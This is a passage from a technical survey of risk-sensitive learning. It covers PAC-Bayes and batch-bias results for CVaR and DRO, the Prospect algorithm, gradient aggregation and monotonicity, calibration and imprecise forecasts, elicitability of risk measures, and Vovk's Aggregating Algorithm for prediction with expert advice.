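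Some later guarantees are broader. *Spectral risk-based learning using unbounded losses* (2021) drops the assumption of bounded losses, but covers only one learning procedure instead of all models at once. *Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals* (2022) gives bounds that hold simultaneously for all models in a class and for a broad class of risk measures, so a designer can compare several criteria on one sample without a separate guarantee for each.

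### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds start from a prior, a probability distribution over models that the learner fixes without using the sample. Training produces a second distribution, the posterior, and the bound is smaller when the posterior stays close to the prior. For losses between 0 and 1 and $n$ independent examples, a classical bound on the gap between expected and empirical risk is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \log(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}},$$

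where $P$ is the prior, $Q$ is the posterior and both risks are averages over models drawn from $Q$. "Disintegrated" bounds instead cover a single model $h$ drawn once from $Q$. They replace the KL divergence with $K(h)$, the logarithm of the ratio between the posterior and prior densities at $h$, or zero if that is negative.

*PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* applies this approach to the worst weighted average of group risks. The opponent starts from reference weights $p_g$, must stay within an f-divergence ball around them, and may multiply no weight by more than $1/a$. Without the ball, the criterion is CVaR of the group risks. With $k$ groups and $n_g$ examples in group $g$, the population value exceeds the sample value by at most

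$$\sqrt{\sum_g p_g\,\frac{K(h) + \log(2k\sqrt{n_g}/\delta)}{2a\,n_g}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The losses must lie between 0 and 1, the examples must be independent, and every group must appear in the sample. The choice of f-divergence and the size of the ball do not affect the bound, which uses only the cap of $1/a$.

Suppose two groups have 9,000 and 1,000 examples, with $a = 0.2$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $K(h) = 10$. If the reference weights match the groups' shares, the bound is about 0.10. With equal reference weights it is about 0.16, because the small group's risk is harder to estimate and now counts for more.

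If each example is its own group, every $n_g$ is 1 and the bound is useless. For this case the paper gives a separate bound, of order $1/(a\sqrt n)$, on how far the sample CVaR deviates from its expected value. That expected value is below the population CVaR, so the bound does not directly limit the population CVaR. An earlier bound by Mhammedi and colleagues does limit it, with an error of order $1/\sqrt{an}$ up to logarithmic factors, but only on average over models drawn from the posterior.

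In experiments on four datasets with very unequal classes, a small network trained to minimise the bound got its best F-scores when each class was its own group. Larger values of $a$ gave tighter bounds but not the best predictions. The researchers learned the prior from half of the training data and then updated the model on the other half with a learning rate of only $10^{-8}$. The final model probably differed little from the prior, so the second half served mainly as a test set.

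### Why small batches underestimate the tail

Suppose 5% of examples are hard, with a loss of 1, and the rest have a loss of 0, so that CVaR at fraction 0.05 is 1. In a batch of 32, CVaR is a weighted average of the two largest losses, with weight 0.625 on the largest and 0.375 on the second largest. It is 0 in the 19% of batches with no hard example, 0.625 in the 33% with exactly one, and 1 in the remaining 48%, so it averages 0.68. The average rises to about 0.90 for batches of 320 and about 0.97 for batches of 3,200.

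On average, the CVaR computed on a batch is never higher than the CVaR of the whole population. The population CVaR uses the single threshold that minimises the average over the whole population, whereas each batch uses the threshold that gives the smallest value on that batch. The average of these separate minima cannot exceed the minimum of the average. DRO over f-divergence balls has the same bias, because weight can move between examples within a batch but not from an easy batch to a hard one.

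Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, bound the bias for batches of size $n$. For CVaR the bias is at most of order $1/\sqrt{an}$, and it reaches that order in the example with losses of 0 and 1. If the losses have no large gaps near the threshold, the bias shrinks like $1/n$. Their proof also shows that training on small batches minimises a rank-weighted average of the losses, with weights that rise gradually instead of jumping at the threshold as CVaR's do. With batches of 32 and $a = 0.05$, a loss at the 90th percentile gets 2.3 times its ordinary weight and one at the 99th gets 17 times, whereas exact CVaR would give them 0 and 20 times.

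### Thresholds, larger batches and multilevel estimates

One remedy is to learn the threshold along with the model, as Fan and colleagues did for the average top-k loss. This removes the bias at any batch size but makes the gradients noisy. When $a = 0.05$ and the threshold is nearly right, 95% of examples contribute nothing to the model's gradient, and the gradients of the other 5% are multiplied by 20. The corresponding formula for a chi-square ball of fixed radius has a second auxiliary variable. Levy and colleagues cite Namkoong and Duchi as reporting that training with this formula fails to converge in practice.

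A larger batch reduces both the bias and the noise, but computing it costs more. Levy and colleagues reduce that cost with a multilevel estimate, which imitates a large batch while usually drawing a much smaller one:

1. Pick a level $J$, equal to 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on up to a maximum.
2. Draw $2^J n_0$ examples, where $n_0$ is a small base size.
3. Compute the gradient of the batch objective on the first $n_0$ examples.
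4. Compute the gradient on all the examples and subtract the average of the gradients on the two halves.
5. Divide this difference by the probability of the level, and add it to the gradient from step 3.

The difference in step 4 estimates how much the average gradient changes when the batch size doubles. Dividing this difference by the probability of drawing its level compensates for how rarely that level is drawn. On average, the result equals the total change in the average gradient from the base batch size to the largest. With $n_0 = 32$ and a largest batch of 2,048, the method needs an average of 224 examples per training step.

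The next table gives the number of gradient evaluations needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest CVaR on $N$ training examples, up to constant and logarithmic factors. It assumes bounded convex losses with bounded slopes.

| Method | Evaluations | $a = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $N = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| ERM on small batches, for comparison | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 100 |
| CVaR, whole sample at every step | $N/\varepsilon^2$ | 1,000,000 |
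| CVaR, learned threshold | $1/(a^2\varepsilon^2)$ | 40,000 |
| CVaR, multilevel estimate | $1/(a\varepsilon^2)$ | 2,000 |

Levy and colleagues proved that no method of this type can improve on the last row in the worst case, apart from logarithms. Their analysis also covers a learner that draws every example afresh from the population, so for these losses the last row is a bound on data as well as computation. It confirms that the price of a small tail is a factor of $1/a$ and not $1/a^2$. (A multi-distribution learner pays less because it can request examples from the source with the largest loss.)

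For a chi-square ball with a fixed radius, the variance of the multilevel estimate can be too large, so Levy and colleagues replace the limit on the divergence with a penalty and also learn the size of the penalty. This takes on the order of $\rho/\varepsilon^3$ evaluations for radius $\rho$.

In experiments with linear classifiers for digits and for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the batch methods needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient evaluations than methods that use the whole sample at every step. The bias was negligible even with batches of 10. The multilevel estimate did worse than ordinary batches with a well-tuned size and learning rate, because its gradients were noisier. The simplest remedy may therefore be to try a few batch sizes and check CVaR on a large held-out sample.

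Such a check also detects overfitting, which can happen even when the gradients are unbiased. In Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, which used batches of 100, minimising batch CVaR gave a worse test CVaR than ERM after about 40 passes through the data. Once a network fits every training example, reweighting the examples has little effect.

### Prospect

Mehta, Roulet and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Bias and Variance Reduction*, remove the bias by remembering old losses. Their algorithm, Prospect, minimises spectral risk measures with a penalty on how far the opponent moves the weights from uniform. It stores the most recent loss, gradient and weight of every training example. In the version they used for experiments, each step works as follows:

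1. Draw one example and compute its current loss and gradient.
2. Multiply the gradient by $n$ times the example's worst-case weight, which comes from the table of stored losses.
3. Subtract the example's stored gradient, multiplied by $n$ times its stored weight, and add the weighted sum of all stored gradients.
4. Update the model in the direction opposite to the result.
5. Store the new loss and gradient, and recompute the worst-case weights.

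The table lets the algorithm rank an example against the whole sample rather than only its batch. As the model converges, the stored losses become accurate and the bias disappears. The correction in step 3 removes the noise in the same way, so the learning rate can stay constant.

For smooth convex losses with a quadratic penalty on the parameters, Mehta and colleagues proved that the error shrinks by a constant factor per step, provided that the penalty on the opponent is positive. If that penalty is also large enough, the number of steps is of order

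$$(n + \kappa\,\kappa_\sigma)\log(1/\varepsilon),$$

where $\kappa$ measures how unevenly curved the regularised losses are and $\kappa_\sigma$ is $n$ times the largest rank weight. For CVaR, $\kappa_\sigma$ is $1/a$. With 10,000 examples, $\kappa = 100$ and $a = 0.05$, the second term is only 2,000, so the small tail adds little to the cost. The penalty on the opponent need not change the answer either. If all the losses differ at the best model for the unpenalised objective, a small enough penalty has exactly the same minimiser.

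Mehta and colleagues tested Prospect on linear models with fixed features, including features from pretrained networks. Prospect was often two to three times as fast as its competitors. For CVaR at one half on a dataset about concrete, it reached a relative error of $10^{-8}$ in less than half as many passes through the data as LSVRG, an earlier method for spectral risks. Stochastic gradient descent with batches of 64 did not converge at any learning rate on the regression datasets. This is compatible with Levy and colleagues' results on small batches, because a bias too small to affect predictions meaningfully can still prevent convergence to eight decimal places.

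More exact optimisation did not always improve the model. In predicting income, gradient descent stopped reducing the error in CVaR at about a tenth of its initial value, but its predictions differed less between racial groups than those of Prospect, the more exact method. On product reviews, the worst group's error was 77.4% with Prospect and 77.5% with a competing method.

These comparisons count evaluations of losses and gradients, and leave out the work of recomputing the weights at every step. Memory is a bigger obstacle for neural networks. For 10,000 examples and a million parameters, a table with one gradient per example has ten billion entries. A linear model needs only one stored number per example, because each example's gradient is a multiple of its input.

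### Combining gradients without looking at the losses

CVaR and DRO set the weights based on the losses, whereas many training methods apply a nonlinear rule directly to the gradients. For example, gradient clipping shortens any gradient above a certain length, and robust rules discard unusual gradients. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) proved in *Dangerous Liaisons of Convex Learning and Non-Affine Aggregation* that such rules can destroy a property that much of convex optimisation depends on.

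The property is monotonicity. A gradient map $G$ is monotone if

$$\langle \theta - \omega,\; G(\theta) - G(\omega)\rangle \ge 0$$

for all parameter settings $\theta$ and $\omega$. This means that the slope in any direction never decreases as we move in that direction, which is true of every differentiable convex function. With at least two parameters, a rule $F$ for combining gradients keeps this property for all convex losses if and only if

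$$F(g_1,\dots,g_n) = \sum_i \alpha_i g_i + C,$$

with fixed weights $\alpha_i \ge 0$ and a fixed vector $C$. Boudou and colleagues call these rules positively affine. Ordinary averaging is one of them.

Clipping the gradients of a convex loss can produce vectors that are not the gradients of any convex function. One example is the convex loss $\frac12(\theta_1+\theta_2)^2 + 3\theta_1$. As we move from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, its gradient changes from $(3,0)$ to $(4,1)$, so the slope in the direction of movement rises from 3 to 4. If we clip both gradients to length 1, they become $(1,0)$ and about $(0.97, 0.24)$, and the slope falls from 1 to about 0.97, which cannot happen with a convex function.

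The general proof works in the same way. Suppose that changing one example's gradient from $v$ to $u$ changes the rule's output in a direction other than $u - v$. Then some direction has a positive inner product with $u - v$ but a negative one with the change in output. A quadratic loss can have gradient $v$ at the start of a step in this direction and $u$ at the end, while the other examples have linear losses, so their gradients stay constant. The combined gradient is then not monotone. A rule that avoids this for every $u$ and $v$ must be positively affine.

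Losing monotonicity weakens convergence guarantees. If a rule is non-affine at a point where the combined gradient is zero, then for some convex losses and starting points, the next step moves the parameters further from that point, however small the step. The average of the parameters over the run may still converge, but there is no general guarantee that the final parameters will.

The second concerns stability, meaning how little the trained model changes when we replace one training example. With ordinary averaging, smooth convex losses and a small enough step size, an update never pushes two parameter settings further apart. Two training runs whose data differ in one example can then diverge only because of that example. Under a non-affine rule, the update itself can push the parameter settings apart, which adds a term to the stability bound and weakens the resulting guarantee for new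 data. The size of this term depends on the rule and the problem, and Boudou and colleagues leave it to later work.

Every rule that resists corrupted gradients has this problem for some convex losses, because a single bad gradient can move the output of a non-constant affine rule arbitrarily far. But the theorem still allows such rules to preserve monotonicity on particular problems. For example, taking a trimmed mean of each coordinate separately preserves it if every loss is a sum of functions of single parameters.

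The theorem doesn't apply to the exact gradient of CVaR, because that gradient depends on the losses and $F$ receives only the per-example gradients. For example, two examples with losses $\theta$ and $-\theta$ have gradients 1 and −1 everywhere, so any fixed rule that uses only the gradients gives the same output for every $\theta$. The larger loss is $|\theta|$, whose slope rises from −1 to 1 as $\theta$ passes zero. As $\theta$ increases, a learner that also uses the losses shifts its weight to the one that is growing, which keeps the objective convex and its gradient monotone.

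Boudou and colleagues list Hashimoto and colleagues' adaptive reweighting as an example of non-affine aggregation, where the weights may depend on the gradients or on the state of the model. But if the losses are convex and the weights are the exact worst-case weights for the current losses, the combined gradient is that of a convex DRO objective and is therefore monotone.

Monotonicity is not enough for stability, because CVaR's gradient jumps when an example enters or leaves the tail. Levy and colleagues smooth these jumps with a KL penalty of size $\nu$ on the opponent, which lowers the objective by at most $\nu\log(1/a)$, or about 0.03 at $a = 0.05$ and $\nu = 0.01$. With smooth convex losses and a small enough step size, exact gradient steps on the smoothed objective again never increase the distance between two parameter settings. Clipping each example's gradient before combining the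 gradients would remove that guarantee.

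## How the aggregation changes the optimal prediction

With unlimited data and computation, a learner could find the exact minimiser of any of these objectives. This minimiser is sometimes the model ERM would have chosen, and in other cases a model whose probabilities are too high or too low for some of the sources.

### Calibration and proper losses

Many classifiers output a probability instead of a yes or no. Such a classifier is calibrated if events it gives a probability of 0.3 happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Someone who forecasts the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated, but the forecasts are not much use because they never change.

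A loss on probabilities is proper if reporting the true probability gives the smallest expected loss, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. If the true probability is $\eta$ and the report is $q$, the expected log loss is

$$-\eta \log q - (1-\eta)\log(1-q).$$

The derivative of the expected log loss with respect to $q$ is zero only at $q = \eta$, so the log loss is strictly proper. Squared error is also strictly proper, but absolute error isn't. At $\eta = 0.3$, the expected absolute error is $0.3 + 0.4q$, which is smallest at $q = 0$.

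The expected loss of the true report is called the generalised entropy of $\eta$, written $H(\eta)$. It measures how hard the event is to predict. For the log loss it is Shannon's entropy, which peaks at $\eta = 0.5$.

The expected value of any proper loss is the sum of a calibration error and a refinement term. The refinement term is the average entropy that remains once we know the forecast. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, ERM with a strictly proper loss finds the true probability for each input. These probabilities are calibrated and have the smallest possible refinement term.

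### Error rates under CVaR and DRO

Changing the aggregation has the least effect when the loss is zero-one. Suppose a classifier errs on a fraction $e$ of examples. If $e$ is below $a$, the worst fraction $a$ contains every mistake, and otherwise it contains nothing but mistakes. So

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a = \min\{1,\; e/a\}.$$

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Boosted CVaR Classification* that any deterministic classifier with the lowest error rate also has the lowest CVaR. If the lowest error rate is below $a$, the two criteria have exactly the same minimisers. Otherwise, every such classifier has a CVaR of 1, whether its error rate is 6% or 60%.

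Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, had already proved a similar result for DRO over f-divergence balls. As long as the worst-case error is below 1, DRO ranks classifiers exactly as the ordinary error rate does. The opponent's best strategy is to raise the weight of all mistakes by one factor and lower the weight of all correct answers by another, so the worst-case error depends only on the total share of mistakes. For a chi-square ball of radius 1/8, the earlier formula gives a worst-case error of $e + 0.5\sqrt{e(1-e)}$, where $e$ is the ordinary error rate. The worst-case error is 25% when $e$ is 10%, 40% when $e$ is 20%, and reaches 100% when $e$ is 80%. Holland treats both results as cases of criterion collapse.

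Learners usually train on a smoother loss, so the collapse need not be exact in practice. For this case, Hu and colleagues also proved that with unlimited data, an unrestricted model class and a standard training loss, some DRO solution makes the same decisions as the best classifier for the training distribution. For restricted models with a single output, they proved that any point to which DRO training converges is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, one that reacts more strongly to large errors. This can be desirable in regression, where the training and test losses are the same. In classification, a steeper loss makes the model more sensitive to outliers without necessarily making its error rate more robust.

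These theorems are compatible with Duchi and Namkoong's gains on typewritten digits, because the error on one kind of digit can fall even if the worst case over the whole ball does not.

Hu and colleagues' own remedy was to let the opponent reweight only groups of examples, such as classes, because group error rates do not collapse in this way. They compared linear classifiers on eight datasets. Test errors on four of them, in per cent, were:

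| Dataset | Error, ERM | Error, DRO over examples | Error, DRO over classes | Worst case, ERM | Worst case, DRO over examples | Worst case, DRO over classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Letter | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 28.9 | 30.6 | 34.7 | 44.1 | 45.0 | 40.0 |
| Satimage | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |

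The worst case here is over changes in class proportions, the shift that the class-based method trains for. Even so, the method did no better than ERM on Satimage.

### Randomised classifiers

Zhai and colleagues avoid the collapse in another way, by drawing a classifier at random for each prediction. An example's expected loss can then lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose five classifiers each err on 10% of examples, and no two err on the same example. Half the examples have an expected loss of 0.2, and the rest have an expected loss of 0. The average error is still 10%, but CVaR at fraction 0.1 is 0.2, compared with 1 for any one of the five classifiers alone. In general, a randomised classifier never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one with the same average error.

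Their algorithm trains a series of classifiers, each with more weight on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. It then uses validation data to choose the probability of drawing each classifier. On four datasets, including COMPAS and CelebA, the mixture had a much lower CVaR than ERM at small fractions and about the same at large ones. With 30 classifiers, training took three to six times as long as ERM.

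As in multi-distribution learning, the improvement holds only on average over the random draws. Zhai and colleagues also point out that people can exploit the randomness, for instance by repeatedly applying for a credit card until the model approves them.

### Two sources with different rates

With a proper loss, the choice of aggregation can change the prediction itself. Suppose 10% of patients at one hospital and 40% at another have a disease, and the model has no inputs, so it must give everyone the same probability. The log losses are:

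| Prediction | First hospital | Second hospital | Mean | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.325 | 0.984 | 0.655 | 0.984 |
| 0.25 | 0.398 | 0.727 | 0.562 | 0.727 |
| 0.40 | 0.551 | 0.673 | 0.612 | 0.673 |

ERM on an equal pool predicts 0.25, the rate in the pool, so its forecast is calibrated for the pool but not for either hospital. Minimising the larger of the two risks gives 0.40, because the second hospital has the larger risk at that prediction and no other prediction reduces it. This forecast matches the second hospital's rate but is four times the first's. Minimax regret gives about 0.24, close to the ERM prediction.

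We can find the prediction that minimises the worst-case loss without comparing every candidate. Suppose the opponent moves first and picks a mixture of the hospitals with disease rate $\eta$. The learner's best reply is to predict $\eta$, which gives an expected loss equal to the entropy $H(\eta)$, so the opponent picks the mixture with the largest entropy. Under the conditions of the minimax theorem, the order of moves does not affect the value of the game, and the learner should predict the rate in that mixture. Here the possible rates run from 0.1 to 0.4, and 0.4 has the largest entropy. If the hospitals' rates were 0.1 and 0.7, the learner should predict 0.5, which is neither hospital's rate.

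This is the maximum-entropy principle that Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid developed for general losses in 2004. Verma and colleagues use it to bound the calibration error in multi-distribution learning. If $Q^*$ is the mixture with the largest entropy, the calibration error on source $Q$ is at most

$$H(Q^*) - H(Q),$$

where both entropies are averages over the inputs. For the first hospital the bound is $0.673 - 0.325 = 0.348$, and the actual calibration error is $0.551 - 0.325 = 0.226$. The sources that are easiest to predict can therefore have the least reliable probabilities. In DRO, a small ambiguity set keeps the entropies close together and so limits the problem.

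Verma and colleagues suggest correcting the probabilities for each source after training, which requires extra data and knowing which source a case comes from. Giving the model the hospital's identity as an input isn't enough by itself. The second hospital's risk would still be at least 0.673, so any prediction between 0.01 and 0.48 for the first hospital would leave the largest risk unchanged.

### Decisions with other costs

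Miscalibration matters most when a forecast's users weigh errors differently from how the designer weighed them in training. Suppose doctors use the forecast to decide whether to order a scan. If a needless scan has a loss of 35 and a missed case a loss of 65, a scan is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 0.35.

With the forecast of 0.40, both hospitals scan everyone, at an average cost per patient of 31.5 in the first hospital and 21 in the second. With ERM's forecast of 0.25, they scan nobody, at costs of 6.5 and 26. The forecast that minimises the worst-case log loss therefore leads to a higher worst-case cost than ERM's. If a needless scan costs 30 and a missed case 70, the ranking reverses, because scanning everyone costs at most 27 per patient and scanning nobody costs at most 28.

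For a single distribution, a model that reports the true probabilities lets every user make the best decision, whatever loss function they use to judge decisions. Verma and colleagues show that under a worst-case objective, this guarantee holds only for loss functions that are consistent with the training loss.

### Forecasting a set of probabilities

One response is to forecast a range, here 0.1 to 0.4, and let each user take the action with the smallest worst-case loss over that range. This gives the right choice in both versions of the scan example. Some decisions require a range. Suppose one action has a loss of 2 in dry weather and 7 in wet, another has losses of 6 and 3, and a compromise has losses of 4 and 5. Someone who knows nothing about the weather and wants the smallest worst-case loss should choose the compromise. But its expected loss is always the average of the other two,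 so no single probability of rain makes it the only best choice.

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, score such a forecast by the loss from the user's action, and then take the worst average score over the set of distributions that generate the data. Their rule is weakly proper, meaning that no forecast scores better than this true set. It isn't strictly proper, because for every loss there are some true sets whose score a single probability can match. But for any given forecast that differs from the true set by more than mixtures of the set's members, there is some loss under which the true set scores strictly better. Forecasting a set is therefore most useful when the designer doesn't know the user's loss.

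When the loss is known, a single probability is often enough. It is again the one with the largest entropy, provided it makes one action strictly best. The first scan example fails this condition because the entropy for its loss peaks at 0.35, where scanning and not scanning have the same expected loss.

Fröhlich and Williamson tested the effect of the training loss by predicting whether people have a job, with the 50 US states as groups. A false positive costs $c$ and a missed positive $1-c$. The table gives the largest average test loss of any state:

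| Training method | $c = 0.1$ | $c = 0.3$ | $c = 0.7$ | $c = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, log loss | 0.0487 | 0.1120 | 0.1337 | 0.0709 |
| Group DRO, log loss | 0.0476 | 0.1104 | 0.1331 | 0.0632 |
| Group DRO, loss for $c = 0.1$ | 0.0463 | 0.1054 | 0.1364 | 0.0779 |
| Group DRO, loss for $c = 0.9$ | 0.0493 | 0.1146 | 0.1310 | 0.0579 |
| Set of 50 state forecasts | 0.0504 | 0.1267 | 0.1440 | 0.0609 |

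At $c = 0.9$, the loss designed for that cost reduced the worst state's loss by 8% compared with the log loss, while the loss designed for $c = 0.1$ did worse than ERM. The differences at the other costs were smaller. Fröhlich and Williamson present the experiments as illustrations of what can happen.

The set of state forecasts usually had the highest loss, but it was the least prone to understate its own loss. Fröhlich and Williamson define calibration for sets by analogy with insurance, where the forecaster insures the user's loss at a price equal to the largest expected loss under the forecast. A forecast is calibrated if, in the worst case over the true distributions, the price exactly covers the average loss. In the experiments, the price for the set of state forecasts was high enough in almost all cases, whereas the other forecasts sometimes greatly underestimated the loss.

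Good decisions and calibration can conflict even in theory. In one example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day costs 0.1 and getting wet costs 0.9. In country A, 40% of days are cloudy, and it rains on 95% of cloudy days and 5% of sunny ones. In country B, 90% of days are cloudy, and it rains on 85% of cloudy days and 15% of sunny ones. The best single forecast uses country A's probabilities, so people carry an umbrella only on cloudy days, and the average loss is at most 0.029 in either country. But this forecast is miscalibrated in country B, where it implies an average loss of 0.009 and the actual average is 0.027. A forecast that gives both countries' probabilities as a range is calibrated, but it leads people to carry an umbrella every day, which raises the worst-case average loss to 0.059.

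Earlier attempts to score sets of probabilities mostly produced impossibility theorems. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) recounts that no continuous rule can make honesty the only best policy while also ensuring calibration and preventing more precise forecasts from dominating. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) uses a simpler notion of calibration that ignores the user's loss. It requires only that the number of events lie between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. A hundred forecasts of "20% to 30%" pass if it rains on 20 to 30 of the days, but a forecaster who always answers "0% to 100%" passes however often it rains.

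### Scoring forecasts of risk

A forecaster may also have to predict the risk itself, such as the CVaR of a bank's loss tomorrow. Only one loss occurs each day, so nobody can compare the forecast with the true CVaR. For some quantities, forecasts can be judged by their average score instead. A quantity is elicitable if some score, computed from the forecast and the observed loss, has an expected value that is smallest only when the forecast equals the true value. Squared error is such a score for the mean, and absolute error is one for the median. Value at risk is also elicitable.

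An elicitable quantity must pass a simple test. If two distributions have the same value $t$, then $t$ minimises the expected score under both, and so under any mixture of them. The mixture must therefore also have the value $t$. CVaR fails this test. At fraction 0.2, model A from the ten-loss example (nine losses of 1 and one of 11) has a CVaR of 6, and so does a model that always has a loss of 6. In an equal mixture, 5% of the losses are 11 and 50% are 6, so the CVaR is

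$$\frac{0.05 \times 11 + 0.15 \times 6}{0.2} = 7.25.$$

Tilmann Gneiting proved this negative result for CVaR in 2011, and Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, extended it to every spectral risk measure except the mean. Among coherent risk measures that depend only on the loss distribution, only certain expectiles are elicitable. An expectile minimises the expected squared error when errors on one side count more than errors on the other. If losses above the forecast count nine times as much as losses below it, the expectile for model A is 6, because $9 \times 0.1 \times (11 - 6) = 0.9 \times (6 - 1)$. It is also 6 for the constant loss and for the mixture.

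This doesn't contradict the threshold formula, because the minimiser there is value at risk and CVaR is only the minimum value.

A learner can therefore still train on CVaR, and a developer can still compute the CVaR of two models on the same test set and choose the model with the lower value. The difficulty arises when forecasts of CVaR change from case to case. An unsuitable score can then be seriously misleading. Ziegel cites a simulation by Gneiting in which some common scores ranked skilful forecasts below one that always predicted no change. Some tests check whether CVaR forecasts are adequate, but they do not directly rank competing methods.

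If the forecasters agree on the correct value at risk, $\lambda$, squared error can rank their CVaR forecasts as it can rank forecasts of any mean, because CVaR is then the mean of $\lambda + \frac{1}{a}[\ell - \lambda]_+$, where $\ell$ is the observed loss.

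## Aggregating losses over time in online prediction

In online prediction, the learner makes a prediction in each round, incurs a loss and adjusts before the next round. For example, a bank that forecasts its losses every day learns how good each forecast was before making the next one, and can rely more on the forecasters who have done well. The learner needs a rule for combining its prediction losses over the rounds.

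### Prediction with expert advice

In the standard version of the problem, the learner has $n$ experts to consult, which may be people, trained models or fixed rules. Each round has three steps:

1. Every expert makes a prediction.
2. The learner sees these predictions and makes its own.
3. The outcome becomes known, and the learner and every expert incur a loss.

The learner's regret towards an expert is the learner's total loss minus the expert's. The goal is to keep this regret small for every expert, including the one that turns out to be best.

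The guarantees do not require the outcomes to come from a distribution, and they hold even if an opponent picks both the outcomes and the experts' predictions to harm the learner. But they only limit the learner's loss relative to the experts' losses, so if all the experts do badly, the learner may too.

### The Aggregating Algorithm

Vladimir Vovk published the Aggregating Algorithm in 1990. It has one setting, the learning rate $\eta > 0$, and works as follows:

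1. Give every expert the weight $w_i = 1/n$.
2. For each possible outcome $\omega$, compute the ceiling
$$g(\omega) = -\frac{1}{\eta}\log \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, e^{-\eta\,\ell_i(\omega)},$$
where $\ell_i(\omega)$ is expert $i$'s loss if the outcome is $\omega$.
3. Make a prediction whose loss is at most $g(\omega)$, whatever the outcome turns out to be.
4. When the outcome is known, multiply each expert's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell_i}$, rescale the weights to sum to 1, and return to step 2.

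The ceiling is a tilted risk with $t = -\eta$, taken over experts instead of examples. It is therefore never above the weighted average of the experts' losses and is usually below it, which makes step 3 difficult. A loss is $\eta$-mixable if step 3 is possible for all weights and all expert predictions.

Suppose two experts with equal weights give rain probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. With the log loss and $\eta = 1$, the ceiling is $-\log 0.7$ if it rains and $-\log 0.3$ if it stays dry. A forecast of 0.7, the average of the two experts' forecasts, has exactly these losses. In this case the weight update in step 4 is Bayes' rule, as *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (Reid, Frongillo and Williamson, 2014) explains.

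For squared error, the average is not the natural choice. *Prediction of Locally Stationary Data Using Expert Advice* (2023) cites Vovk's result that squared error on an interval of length $b - a$ is mixable for $\eta$ up to $2/(b-a)^2$. Probabilities lie in an interval of length 1, so the limit is 2. With $\eta = 2$, the ceilings are 0.116 for rain and 0.455 for dry weather. A forecast of 0.67 has losses of 0.109 and 0.449, which are below the ceilings by about the same margin.

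The absolute error is not mixable for any $\eta$. Suppose two experts with equal weight predict 0 and 1. The ceiling that mixability sets on the forecast's loss is then the same for both outcomes and strictly below one half. But any forecast $p$ has loss $p$ under one outcome and $1-p$ under the other, and one of these is at least one half, which is above the ceiling.

### Why the regret stays constant

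Let $L_i$ be expert $i$'s total loss so far, and let $W_t$ be the average of $e^{-\eta L_i}$ over the experts after round $t$. The ceiling for the outcome that occurs in round $t$ is $-\frac{1}{\eta}\log(W_t/W_{t-1})$. When we add the ceilings over $T$ rounds, the intermediate terms cancel, so the learner's total loss is at most $-\frac{1}{\eta}\log W_T$. Since $W_T$ is at least $\frac{1}{n}e^{-\eta L_i}$ for every single expert,

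$$L_{\text{learner}} \le L_i + \frac{\log n}{\eta}.$$

The regret bound does not depend on the number of rounds. With 1,000 experts and the log loss, the regret is at most 6.9 after ten rounds or ten million. For squared error on probabilities, it is at most 3.5. If the learner starts with unequal weights $w_i$, then $\log(1/w_i)$ replaces $\log n$, so the bound is smaller for experts with larger initial weights.

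Vovk also proved that only mixable losses allow constant regret. For other convex losses between 0 and 1, such as the absolute error, *Prediction with Expert Advice under Discounted Loss* (Chernov and Zhdanov, 2010) gives a strategy with regret of at most $\sqrt{T \log n}$ over $T$ rounds with $n$ experts. For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 263.

The constant is hard to improve. *Generalized Mixability via Entropic Duality* (2014) describes another of Vovk's results, that if the numbers of experts and rounds may both grow, no learner can guarantee a regret below $(\log n)/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the largest value for which the loss is mixable. Reid and colleagues had hoped that replacing the exponential weights with other update rules would help. Mhammedi and Williamson (2018), in *Constant Regret, Generalized Mixability, and Mirror Descent*, then showed that these rules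 give constant regret only for losses where exponential weights already do, and that exponential weights have the lowest worst-case regret.

### Four axioms for combining losses

The regret above adds up the losses, as ERM does. Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues ask what else a learner could reasonably do. They consider rules that turn any list of non-negative losses into one non-negative number, and propose four axioms:

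- Continuity: a tiny change in one loss changes the aggregate only slightly.
- Monotonicity: raising any loss raises the aggregate.
- Associativity: one can split the list into two consecutive blocks, aggregate each block, and then aggregate the two results, without changing the answer.
- Loss compatibility: losses of zero aggregate to zero.

Every rule that satisfies all four is a quasi-sum,

$$Q_u(x_1,\dots,x_T) = u^{-1}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(x_t)\Big),$$

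for some continuous, strictly increasing function $u$ with $u(0) = 0$.

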